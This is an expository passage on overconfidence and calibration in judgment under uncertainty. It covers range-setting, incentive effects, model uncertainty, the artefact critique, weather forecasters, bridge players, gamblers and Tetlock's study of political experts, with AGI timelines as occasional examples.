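### Ranges that tell the listener something

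Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster proposed in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) that people set ranges as they would in conversation, trading some accuracy for information. Someone who asks when a train will arrive, for example, wants a more precise answer than "between now and midnight", even though that answer is safer. When Yaniv and Foster gave participants the true value of a quantity and asked them to compare ranges for it, the participants often preferred a narrow range that just missed the value to a very wide one that contained it.

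A simple formula shows how far this preference could shrink a range. Suppose a listener's dissatisfaction is

(error ÷ width) + ln(width)

where the error is the distance from the middle of the range to the true value. The listener dislikes errors, but minds them less if the speaker has admitted to being unsure by giving a wide range, and the listener also dislikes width for its own sake. The speaker does best on average to make the range exactly as wide as his average error. If his errors follow a normal distribution, that range contains the true value only 31% of the time. He would look very overconfident to a psychologist who had asked for a 90% range, although he had simply answered a different question from the one on the page.

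The wish to be helpful can't fully explain why people's ranges are too narrow. Gordon Pitz's participants preferred to bet on the middle of their distributions, but people who had narrowed their ranges only to be helpful would have known that the outer parts were the better bet. Alpert and Raiffa's students also gave ranges that were far too narrow when asked for the lowest and highest possible values, which is hard to read as a request for a helpful answer.

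### Audiences that reward certainty

Forecasters who speak to the public, an employer or investors may gain by sounding sure, even when the reward looks fair. Suppose an audience gives a forecaster credit in proportion to his stated certainty when he is right, and takes away the same amount when he is wrong. A forecaster who believes he has a 70% chance of being right then does best to claim certainty, as he would if scored on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Even if no one exaggerates, an audience that listens to whoever sounds surest will mostly hear overconfident people.

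Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy (2012) found that people who overrated their own abilities seemed more competent to others and gained higher status in groups. They measured overconfidence mainly by how participants ranked themselves against other people, so the finding is better evidence about overplacement than about narrow ranges.

It is hard to tell from a public statement whether someone is sure or only wants to appear sure. Before Challenger exploded on the space shuttle's twenty-fifth mission, NASA officially estimated the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 launches. Plous asks whether NASA believed this estimate or needed to look confident, and turns to laboratory experiments because the historical record can't answer that question.

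In the laboratory, people are overconfident even when it costs them money. Plous reports that in one of Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1977 experiments, 39 of 42 participants agreed to bet on answers they had given odds of at least 50 to 1, though the bets would have lost them more than $140 in total. In another version, the researchers played the bets for real, and 13 of 19 participants accepted. An audience may add to people's overconfidence but cannot explain all of it.

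Bets are an imperfect measure of belief, however. Chip Heath and Tversky recruited people who considered themselves experts in either football or politics, but not both, and had them predict 40 games and election results. The participants ranked bets on their own predictions against lotteries with the same stated chance of winning. They preferred their predictions in the field they knew, then the lottery, then their predictions in the other field. According to Tversky, the lottery would have won about 70% of the time, predictions in the weaker field 65% and predictions in the stronger field only 60%. Betting on their expertise instead of the lottery reduced the participants' expected winnings by about 15%. Some people may therefore bet on a forecast because they enjoy backing their own judgment, not only because they believe the odds they state.

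Audiences can also make people too cautious. Tversky and Griffin asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. The colleagues gave their likelier choice an average probability of 66%, and 23 of the 24 took it. Tversky and Griffin suggest that the colleagues may have been reluctant to appear overconfident, or may have enjoyed feeling free to choose. The Canadian intelligence analysts, whose profession discourages overstatement, were underconfident too. An audience can push forecasters toward either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on what it punishes. If it rewards one particular answer, such as an early date for AGI, the forecast will be shifted toward that answer as well as having a range that is too narrow or too wide.

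### Reasoning inside one model

A forecaster who works out a probability from a model usually reports the model's answer, which is the probability assuming that the model is right. The full probability of an event has two parts:

P(event) = P(model right) × P(event if right) + P(model wrong) × P(event if wrong)

For very small risks, the chance that the analysis is wrong can matter more than the estimated risk. Suppose someone was 99% sure of the analysis behind NASA's estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on each launch, and thought the risk was one in 100 if the analysis was wrong. The total risk would then be about one in 9,100 per launch, eleven times NASA's figure, and nearly all of it would come from the 1% chance of a mistake. The Challenger accident was strong evidence of a mistake, because if NASA's figure had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25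 launches would have been about one in 4,000.

Ranges shrink for the same reason. Consider a forecaster who extends a trend line through ten yearly measurements. If she takes the scatter of the points around the line as her only source of error, her range is equally wide for every future year. But she has estimated the slope from ten points, and a small error in the slope grows with distance. The standard formula for a straight-line trend multiplies the width by

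√(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

where n is the number of measurements, x the year she is forecasting, m the average year in her data and S the sum of the squared distances of her years from that average. For the next year, the range should be about 1.2 times as wide as the scatter suggests, and for ten years ahead, about 1.9 times. This is one possible reason why economists judge their uncertainty well up to a year ahead and badly beyond that.

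A formula that extends a trend in a straight line can produce an overconfident forecast because it leaves out the chance that the trend will change. Suppose a forecaster's model gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the model is wrong, in which case she would give those years only 20%. Her overall probability for the decade is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. This calculation doesn't determine whether the 15 percentage points she removed belong before 2030 or after 2040.

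There is less experimental evidence that overconfidence comes from failing to consider missing information than that it comes from the search for reasons or the use of small samples. Most of the familiar examples come from disasters such as Challenger. *Known Unknowns* (2015) comes closest to a psychological account. According to the paper, many theories assume that people base their confidence on the balance of the evidence they have. It proposes that confidence also depends critically on whether people think about the information they know they lack. People can easily forget about missing information when they use a model, because the model includes only the inputs its maker thought of.

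### The case that overconfidence is an artefact

In the 1990s, a group of psychologists began to argue that people judge probabilities better than the experiments suggest. *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?* (Ayton and Pascoe, 1995) reviews the general argument that much of the evidence for cognitive biases comes from unsuitable tasks.

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting (1991) applied it to quiz questions, and Peter Juslin developed a similar argument. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger may go by a cue, such as which has a team in the top football league. If the cue points to the larger city in 80% of all such pairs, a person who follows it and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated. But experimenters like questions with surprising answers. If an experimenter uses 20 pairs in which the cue misleads and 20 in which it works,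 the same person will be 80% confident and 50% right, and will seem badly overconfident. When Gigerenzer and colleagues drew pairs of large German cities at random, the overconfidence practically disappeared.

Gigerenzer's group also asked people how many questions they thought they had got right overall. Tversky and Griffin acknowledge that overconfidence greatly diminishes or disappears in these estimates. They see no contradiction, because a person can be too sure of each answer while knowing that some must be wrong.

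Juslin, Winman and Olsson extended the criticism to the hard-easy effect in 2000. They argued partly from the problem already mentioned, that the same wrong answers are used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. The limits of the scale are another problem. When a question has two possible answers, people have to give a probability between 50% and 100%, so someone who is only guessing can err only by being overconfident, and someone who is bound to be right can err only by being too cautious.

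Random error can produce a similar pattern without tricky questions. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, considered a judge who has a sound sense of the probability but reports it with some random variation. Suppose events with true chances of 60%, 70% and 80% are equally common. The judge is equally likely to report each chance correctly, ten points too high or ten points too low. That makes nine equally likely combinations:

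| Reported probability | Combinations | True chances behind the report | Share of events that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 2 | 60%, 70% | 65% |
| 70% | 3 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 2 | 70%, 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 1 | 80% | 80% |

The judge says 90% only when the true chance is 80% and the error happens to be upward, so events given 90% occur 80% of the time. Events given 50% occur 60% of the time. The calibration curve is too flat, as an overconfident person's would be, but this judge has no bias because the errors cancel out. The average report and the average outcome are both 70%.

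Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier studies and found that judges looked overconfident when the researchers sorted the judgments by stated probability, but underconfident when they sorted the same judgments by true probability. Random error could therefore explain why some studies found overconfidence while older experiments with large samples found people too cautious, a contradiction that Griffin and Tversky had tried to resolve with strength and weight. But random error doesn't easily account for the coin experiment, in which the median answer fell steadily from 92.5% to 60% as the samples grew longer, even though the correct answer was 88% for all four samples. Errors unrelated to sample length would not have produced that decline.

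Whether overconfidence is a bias or the effect of random error matters less to people who use forecasts. When the judge in the table says 90%, the best estimate is 80%, as it would be if the judge habitually exaggerated.

### What survives the criticism

Tricky questions can't be the only reason for overconfidence, because people are also overconfident when nobody knows the answers yet. Tversky and Griffin asked 111 students about future events to avoid selecting tricky questions, and the students were still overconfident by 15 points. The study used only twelve events, so a few surprising outcomes could have affected the result. Plous cites a larger set of experiments by Lee Ross and his colleagues, in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own and other people's behavior and were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points.

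Random error in judgments can explain why events given a 90% chance happen less than 90% of the time. It flattens the calibration curve but leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy, unless the ends of the scale restrict the errors. So it can't explain why a group is 77% confident on average but right only 62% of the time.

Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll, Claudia González-Vallejo and Sema Barlas (1999) designed three experiments to separate real bias from these statistical effects. They found some overconfidence overall, but little on questions with two possible answers and a great deal on questions that asked for a range. Overconfidence also varied across subject areas and people, but it did not depend on difficulty once they had removed the statistical effects. The critics were therefore largely right about two-choice quizzes, and the hard-easy effect is probably weaker than the early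 studies made it seem.

The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger for ranges. Hansson and colleagues chose countries at random from a complete list, and participants' ranges were still far too narrow. Financial executives also give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast the stock market, which is not a trick question either. Plous describes a test in which Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker asked more than 1,000 people for 90% ranges on ten questions. A calibrated person would get nine or ten right about 74% of the time, but fewer than 1% of the test-takers did. They all answered the same ten questions, so the test alone proves little, but it agrees with the other evidence.

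Random error in the width of ranges lowers their hit rate somewhat. A forecaster's 80% ranges might be the right width on average, but half as wide as they should be on one occasion and one and a half times as wide on the next. If his errors follow a normal distribution, the narrow ranges contain the true value 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71%. The average is below 80% because narrowing a range lowers its hit rate more than widening it by the same amount raises it. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that this kind of variation contributes to people's overconfidence, but that the main cause is ranges that are consistently too narrow, some only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Haran, in a dissertation on the subject, calls overprecision the type of overconfidence that is hardest to correct.

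Of the proposed causes, reliance on a few remembered cases best explains why people do so much worse with ranges than with probabilities. But it isn't a full explanation, because participants in Thomas Brown's 1973 experiment gave ranges that were far too narrow even with the historical data in front of them. One-sided reasoning, or faith in a single model, explains their trust in their own mistaken knowledge better than a shortage of examples does.

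## Why weather forecasters and expert players are well calibrated

Some people state probabilities that match how often the events happen. American weather forecasters are the best-documented example, and psychologists often name expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers alongside them. Plous notes that all three groups get regular feedback on their judgments. Researchers have checked millions of rain forecasts, but the claim about expert bridge players rests mainly on one study, and the claim about oddsmakers on even less.

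### Rain forecasts

The US National Weather Service has given probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. These forecasts are easy to score because each one gives the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a point in the area within a set number of hours, and a rain gauge shows whether that much fell.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked many of these forecasts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Plous plots a calibration curve from their 1984 report next to one for physicians diagnosing pneumonia. The forecasters' points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, and most of the physicians' points lie below it.

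Calibration alone does not show that forecasts are useful, so meteorologists also calculate a skill score, the percentage by which a set of forecasts improves on the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, report a skill score of about 31% for the forecasts that Murphy and Winkler examined in 1977.

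Bickel and Kim recorded 169,163 rain forecasts from The Weather Channel's website over 14 months, for 42 American cities and up to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but lower ones were not. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

Most of this error came from forecasting too high a chance of rain. The channel's average same-day forecast was 23%, and it rained 18% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect that the software is the cause. The channel's meteorologists change the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusts the numbers to fit, so they don't enter a probability themselves. The program classes any chance up to 29% as dry, and it seems to make little distinction among chances in that range.

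In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) used almost 13 million forecasts from 734 weather stations over two years to compare the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. Most of the National Weather Service's probabilities failed their calibration test. Among its warm-season forecasts for the next day, only 10% and 90% passed, though 20% and 30% came very close. Between 40% and 80%, it rained more often than forecast, and adding five percentage points to each of those forecasts would have improved them.

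However, with so much data, even a small error is enough to fail the test. A forecaster who says 50% on 20,000 occasions would fail if the event happened 51% of the time. The test also treats the forecasts as independent, although one storm can bring rain to dozens of stations. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for this would make the test easier to pass. An error of five points is also small compared with those of Friedman's security officials.

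The government forecasts also had considerable skill. Their next-day skill score was 47% in the cooler half of the year and 36% in the warmer half, compared with 42% and 33% for The Weather Channel.

### Temperature ranges

Since people are most overconfident when they give ranges, temperature is a harder test than rain. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, describe an experiment at the National Weather Service's office in Denver. Between August 1972 and March 1973, two experienced forecasters gave ranges for the coming high and low temperatures. They built each range by repeatedly dividing the possibilities into two equally likely parts:

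1. They named a temperature that the true value was equally likely to fall above or below.
2. They divided the lower half at the point where both parts seemed equally likely, and then divided the lowest part again.
3. They did the same with the upper half.

This produced a 50% range and a 75% range on each of 132 occasions. The true temperatures fell as follows:

| | Below the range | Inside | Above the range |
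|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ranges, if calibrated | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% ranges, actual | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| 75% ranges, if calibrated | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 75% ranges, actual | 11% | 73% | 16% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The Harvard students did far worse with their 50% ranges. The forecasters' misses also fell fairly evenly above and below their ranges, so the ranges were about right in both width and position. They were also narrow enough to be informative, averaging about 6°F wide for the 50% ranges and 12°F for the 75% ranges.

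The experiment was limited, because only two forecasters gave these ranges and neither had to give a 98% range, the kind on which other people do so badly. Murphy and Winkler expected larger errors on days when the forecasters gave wider ranges, but found no strong relationship. The forecasters apparently knew how large their errors usually were, but had only a rough idea of when the errors would be larger.

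### Longer lead times and the missing 50%

Calibration need not get worse as forecasts reach further ahead, even though the weather becomes harder to predict. Bickel and Kim note that a probability should match the frequency of rain whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about next week's weather can stay calibrated by giving a probability close to the base rate. Forecasts lose resolution at longer range and should become less extreme.

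The Weather Channel's forecasts followed this pattern for six days and then broke it. It rained about 21% of the time in Bickel and Kim's data, yet the channel gave these forecasts:

| Days ahead | Skill score | Forecasts of 0% | Forecasts of 50% | Forecasts of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 35.9% | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 16.1% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 16% | 0.4% | 3% |
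| 8 | −12.0% | 20% | 0.6% | 24% |
| 9 | −8.2% | 20% | 0.7% | 15% |

Whatever chance of rain the channel forecast nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time. A calibrated forecaster would have stayed within that range. Someone who said 21% every day would have forecast more accurately than the channel at eight and nine days ahead.

The channel's meteorologists rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so those forecasts were essentially raw computer output. Bickel and Kim conclude that the meteorologists added considerable skill to the nearer forecasts, but how much is hard to say because those were also the easier ones. CustomWeather also did poorly at longer range. From the seventh day on, its forecasts were worse than simply forecasting the base rate, and its founder told the researchers that the company had to work out those probabilities from predicted amounts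 of rain.

The Weather Channel deliberately issued few 50% forecasts. According to Bickel and colleagues, it believed that its audience would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. But a 50% chance of rain is more than twice the usual risk where it rains on about 22% of days, so such a forecast gives people a good deal of information. The Weather Channel made its forecasts worse by avoiding 50% in order to sound more informative.

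### Seasonal outlooks

Every month, the Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, gives the chances that three-month seasons up to about a year ahead will be cool, near normal or warm, and dry, near normal or wet. Each category covers a third of the outcomes between 1961 and 1990, so the base rate for each is one in three. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) checked four years of these outlooks.

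The forecasters' largest error was that they did not allow for 1995 to 1998 being warmer and wetter than the earlier period. This error had little to do with overconfidence. For seasons starting two weeks after the forecast, they gave warm conditions an average chance of 35%, but 49% of the outcomes were warm.

The forecasters could still tell which seasons were more likely to be warm, but they were too cautious about the difference. When their forecast chance of a warm season was ten percentage points higher, warm seasons were about 18 points more frequent. They were overconfident about monthly rainfall. When their forecast chance of a wet month was ten points higher, wet months were only four points more frequent. Their forecasts of rainfall more than seven months ahead were no use.

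Four years provide few independent tests because the seasons overlap and neighboring regions share the same weather, so the size of these errors might be different in another period. But the outlooks show that the same group of experienced forecasters can be too cautious, too sure or wrong in direction, depending on what they are forecasting. The temperature forecasts needed a newer base rate, and making them less certain would have made them worse.

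### Bridge players

Bridge is a card game for two pairs. It begins with an auction in which the winning pair commits to a contract to take a certain number of tricks. One member of that pair, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards to try to make the contract, while the other pair tries to prevent it. Good players need to judge their chance of making the contract, because it affects how high they should bid and how they should play.

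In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren studied how well players estimate the probability that a contract will be made. Plous cites it as evidence that expert players show little or no overconfidence.

Amateurs do much worse. In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated Keren's task at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw. After each auction, the players privately wrote down the chance that the declarer would make the contract. The 190 players made 2,318 forecasts. Declarers made only about 75% of the contracts that players had called certain or almost certain, and about 40% of those that players had called impossible or very unlikely.

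Wishful thinking doesn't explain these errors. The declarer and his partner want the contract to succeed and their opponents want it to fail, but all of them gave much the same probabilities.

The amateurs also had plenty of feedback, since a tournament had 27 deals and players learned within minutes whether each contract had succeeded. So repetition and quick feedback are not enough to make someone calibrated. One possible reason is that bridge players rarely put an exact number on their chances, as Krawczyk and Wilamowski note, and never announce one before the play is over. A player who only felt fairly confident has no definite estimate to compare with the result.

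That can't be the whole explanation, because Keren's experts and amateurs play the same game. The experts may have been answering an easier question, since an expert can infer more from the auction and is less likely to ruin a good contract in play. Because of the hard-easy effect, some of the gap in calibration could come from the experts' skill at bridge rather than a better sense of uncertainty. The bridge studies suggest that expert players can avoid overconfidence, but they don't show why.

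### Oddsmakers, racetracks and professional gamblers

The many people who believe that professional gamblers are also well calibrated often confuse several groups. Keren's experts, for instance, were judging their own card game, which is different from betting for a living.

Oddsmakers set the odds at which a bookmaker accepts bets. Plous includes them in a single sentence about experts who show little or no overconfidence, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since oddsmakers have long practice and soon learn the results. But odds are an imperfect record of what an oddsmaker believes, because bookmakers build in a profit and may change the odds to attract bets to one side.

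There is far more evidence about racetracks. At many tracks, all the bets go into a pool, the track takes a cut, and those who backed the winner share the rest. The share of the money on each horse can therefore serve as the crowd's estimate of its chance of winning. These estimates are broadly sensible, but bettors put too much money on horses with little chance and too little on the favorites. The psychologist Richard Griffith described this well-known flaw, the favorite-longshot bias, in 1949.

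Suppose 2% of the money is on a longshot with a 1% chance of winning, and 40% is on a favorite with a 43% chance. Before the track takes its cut, people who back such longshots lose half their money on average, while people who back such favorites gain 7.5%. If the track keeps 17% of the pool, the average loss is 58% for longshot bettors and 11% for favorite bettors.

On a calibration curve, this bias looks like underconfidence, because the crowd's low probabilities are too high and its high ones are too low. Some economists think bettors know the chances but enjoy the risk. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers (2010) tested this explanation against the theory that bettors misjudge small probabilities. They used bets on the exact order of finish as well as on the winner, and found that the misjudgment theory fitted the data better.

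Racetrack odds are good evidence of how well calibrated bettors are as a group, but poor evidence of how well calibrated each bettor is, because individuals may be very overconfident about different horses and their errors can cancel out in the pool.

The usual evidence that individual professional gamblers are well calibrated is that they make money, but this doesn't prove it. A gambler who thinks he has a 70% chance of winning each even-money bet, when his actual chance is 60%, is overconfident by ten percentage points but still gains an average of 20 cents for every dollar he bets.

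His overconfidence leads him to bet too much. A standard rule, the Kelly criterion, tells a gambler what share of his money to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. This gambler's true chance of winning is 60%, so he should stake 20% of his money each time, and it would then grow by about 2% per bet. Because he believes his chance is 70%, he stakes 40%, and his money slowly shrinks despite his superior knowledge.

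Successful gamblers might also be well calibrated because the overconfident ones go broke and leave. Those who remain could be well calibrated even if gambling taught them nothing. Luck also affects who remains. If 1,000 people each bet on 100 tosses of a fair coin, about 28 will win at least 60 times. To separate learning from selection, a researcher would have to collect probability estimates from a group of beginners and follow all of them for years, including those who quit. Without such records, the claim that gambling makes people well calibrated is little more than a reasonable guess.

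Selection might also explain part of Keren's result, because players become known as experts by winning, and judging contracts well helps them win. It is less likely to explain the weather forecasters' calibration, because they do not go bankrupt when they are overconfident, and their agency's published record includes the forecasts of everyone on duty.

### The conditions for good calibration

Weather forecasters have four advantages: they judge similar cases again and again, they quickly get clear feedback, they have years of practice, and they have some reason to care about being wrong. Most people who do badly in calibration studies lack at least one of these.

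Weather forecasters and expert players repeat the same kind of judgment often enough to see a large sample of their own errors. In one experiment, forecasters at the National Weather Service's St. Louis office gave rain probabilities for three twelve-hour periods on every shift. At 200 shifts a year, a forecaster would make 600 forecasts a year and learn the outcome of each within about two days, whereas people who forecast the arrival of AGI will see at most one outcome.

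The same experiment also shows how much calibration depends on feedback. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, asked 14 forecasters for both the familiar chance of rain at a point and the chance of rain anywhere in the St. Louis area, defined as rain at one or more of twenty gauges. They collected 771 sets of forecasts over the winter of 1972–73.

The chance of rain somewhere in the city is at least as high as the chance at any one point, and it can be much higher. If each of the twenty gauges had an independent 20% chance of rain, the chance that at least one would get wet would be 99%. Gauges in the same city are not independent, so the true figure would be between 20% and 99%.

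The point forecasts were reliable, but the area forecasts were on average far too low and often inconsistent with the forecasters' other answers. In their normal work, the forecasters learned only whether it had rained at the official gauge, so they had never seen how often rain fell somewhere else in the area. Confusion about definitions may also have contributed. In a separate survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36% preferred the area version. But Winkler and Murphy had explained the difference carefully and printed the definitions on every answer sheet.

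It is less clear that penalties for being wrong improve calibration. In two of the Warsaw tournaments, three randomly chosen players could each win up to 200 zlotys, depending on their Brier scores. In the other two, the winners got a fixed 100 zlotys. Paying for accuracy made no difference, though the prizes were small and most players had no chance to improve through practice during the study.

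Earlier experiments on incentives gave conflicting results. Krawczyk and Wilamowski cite a 1993 experiment in which rewards for accurate probabilities improved calibration. They also cite a 1997 experiment in which American participants seemed even more overconfident when researchers judged their confidence by how they valued bets on their answers. Plous mentions a 1974 study in which people became more overconfident when they had more reason to perform well.

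What forecasters are penalized for probably matters more than how large the penalty is. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but an audience may punish a forecaster for sounding unsure. The Weather Channel, for example, has avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it could seem indecisive.

### Calibration outside one's own field

The St. Louis experiment gives some reason to doubt that learning to judge uncertainty in one field makes a person better at it in others, because its forecasters failed on a slightly different question about the same rain.

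The Denver experiment shows that some of the skill can carry over to a new task. The National Weather Service did not ask its forecasters to attach probabilities to temperature ranges, so this was new to the two participants, who had detailed instructions and were encouraged to make a few practice forecasts. But they had years of experience forecasting temperature, and had seen day after day how far their forecasts were from the true value. The St. Louis forecasters had no such feedback on their forecasts of rain across the area.

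If this explanation is right, forecasters learn how large their own errors are for a particular quantity. They can use that knowledge to give a range even if they are used to giving a single number, but they cannot apply it to a quantity whose errors they have never seen. A good record on rain or bridge hands is therefore little reason to trust the width of someone's range for a different kind of event.

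## Tetlock's findings on political experts

Political experts rarely get the steady feedback that weather forecasters do, because the events they forecast are rare, slow and open to argument. For a long time, nobody scored their forecasts either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored them for almost two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock got the idea for his research from arguments about the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. American liberals feared that President Reagan's tough stance would strengthen hardliners in Moscow, while conservatives doubted that the Soviet system could reform itself. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began sweeping reforms. In the interview *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that nobody had foreseen the reforms, yet nearly everyone felt that events had proved them right.

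### How the study worked

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 officials, professors, journalists and others who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the number of forecasts at 82,361, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) puts it at 28,000. Both may be right, because most questions had three possible answers and the larger number, which is about three times the smaller, may count each answer as a separate forecast.

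The three answers were usually no change, more of something or less of it. An expert might have to give the probability, in steps of a tenth, that a country's economic growth would stay about the same, rise or fall. For quantities like growth, "no change" typically meant staying within half a standard deviation of the latest value. If growth had been 2.5% and its standard deviation over the past decade was 1.5 percentage points, "no change" meant growth between 1.75% and 3.25%.

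The experts answered questions about their own specialty and about parts of the world they knew only as well-informed readers. Tetlock also asked how they had arrived at their forecasts, and later asked them to explain the ones that failed. He scored the experts on calibration and resolution, which he called discrimination.

### How often the experts were wrong

About 15% of the events that political experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not, according to a book review in Iowa City Public Library's catalogue entry for *Superforecasting*. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock calls overconfidence the book's major finding and says that events the experts were 90% confident about happened roughly 70% of the time.

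An article in the vLex database gives a worse figure: experts who were 80% confident were right only about half the time. That figure rests on few independent tests because it comes from forecasts about particular cases, such as those made in 1988 about the fate of the Soviet Union.

Specialist knowledge did very little to improve forecasts. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that experts barely outperformed informed non-experts, if at all. Experts did better than undergraduates, according to Steve LeCompte's review of the book. But they were less accurate than simple rules that assume the recent past will continue, and Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they trailed proper statistical models by far more.

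The experts were wrong partly because they expected too much change. Tetlock says that people generally overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Becoming less certain would not fully correct a forecaster who expects too much change, because he also needs to move some probability back to "no change".

### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains that people often cite the study as proof that pundits predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts at a list of possibilities. The chimpanzee was a joking stand-in for random guessing. Jonah Lehrer, a science journalist, went further and wrote that a dart-throwing chimp would have beaten the vast majority of the professionals.

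In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers of Tetlock's book often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They accept that specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or base rates, but write that the book did not show that experts' forecasts were no better than those of "dart-tossing chimps". Tetlock also thinks experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, which his scores did not measure.

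The forecasters often scored worse than someone who gave each of the three outcomes the same probability, but a bad score can come from overconfidence as well as ignorance. Suppose an expert's evidence supports a 50% chance of no change and 25% each for an increase and a decrease. If she states those figures, her expected Brier score, added up over the three outcomes, is 0.625, where lower is better. Giving each outcome a third scores 0.667. If she exaggerates and says 67%, 17% and 17%, her expected score is also 0.667.

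### Hedgehogs and foxes

Whether experts were on the left or the right made little difference to the accuracy of their forecasts. How they reasoned mattered more. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed a line from the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog explains the world with one favorite theory, such as the power of free markets or the approach of ecological collapse. A fox draws on many ideas and accepts that they may conflict.

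He measured this with a questionnaire of thirteen items. In one, he described Berlin's distinction and asked the experts where they would place themselves. In others he asked, for instance, whether they were eager to hear different opinions after making up their minds, and whether politics is more like a cloud than a clock. He used the answers to place each expert on a scale, and many fell somewhere in the middle.

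Foxes had better calibration and better resolution than hedgehogs. Caution could explain their better calibration, since a person who avoids extreme probabilities will rarely be badly overconfident. But caution alone can't improve resolution, so the foxes must also have been better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The foxes still did not beat the simple statistical rules.

Hedgehogs with extreme views did worst when they made long-range forecasts in their own specialty. Foxes gained slightly from specialist knowledge, but hedgehogs were less accurate with it. Looking mainly for reasons that support one's own view would produce this result, because specialists have more facts to choose from and a distant date leaves plenty of time for the events a favorite theory predicts.

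Tetlock also tested how far experts changed their minds. Before the outcome, they estimated how likely their own view was to be correct, and how likely various outcomes were if that view or a rival one was correct. Those estimates determine how much confidence they should lose after a surprise, according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Collins reports that foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%, and that in some exercises hedgehogs revised their confidence in the wrong direction.

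Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view. She says a certain outcome has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is right, and then it happens. Her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%

A typical fox would fall to about 67%, and a typical hedgehog only to 76%.

But hedgehogs err in both directions. Tschoegl and Armstrong point out that the hedgehogs' average forecast was close to the foxes', because optimistic and pessimistic hedgehogs balanced out. So if someone forecasts AGI from a single big idea, such as steady growth in computing power or the uniqueness of the human mind, we have reason to distrust their certainty, but we can't tell from this whether their date is too early or too late.

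Tschoegl and Armstrong also defend hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank and noticed that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possibilities as well as the most likely one. Committed optimists and pessimists marked the ends of that range. This is a good reason to listen to hedgehogs, but not to trust any one hedgehog's probabilities.

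When Tetlock had experts imagine possible futures in detail, more foxes than hedgehogs gave probabilities that added up to more than one. Picturing each scenario made it seem more likely, and the foxes were too willing to believe all of them.

### Explanations after a miss

Experts whose forecasts failed seldom concluded that they had been wrong about the world. They had a small stock of explanations, which Tetlock calls belief-system defenses. Some of them are reasonable in the right circumstances:

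| Defense | Example | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed the reforms would go ahead" | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | "Nobody could have expected the assassination" | The forecast left room for surprises |
| It almost happened | "Quebec very nearly voted to leave Canada" | The forecaster also counts his narrow successes as near misses |
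| Only the timing was off | "The weapons will turn up, so be patient" | The forecaster had given a wide range of dates |
| It was the right mistake | "It was safer to overestimate Saddam Hussein" | The number was meant as a warning, not a probability |
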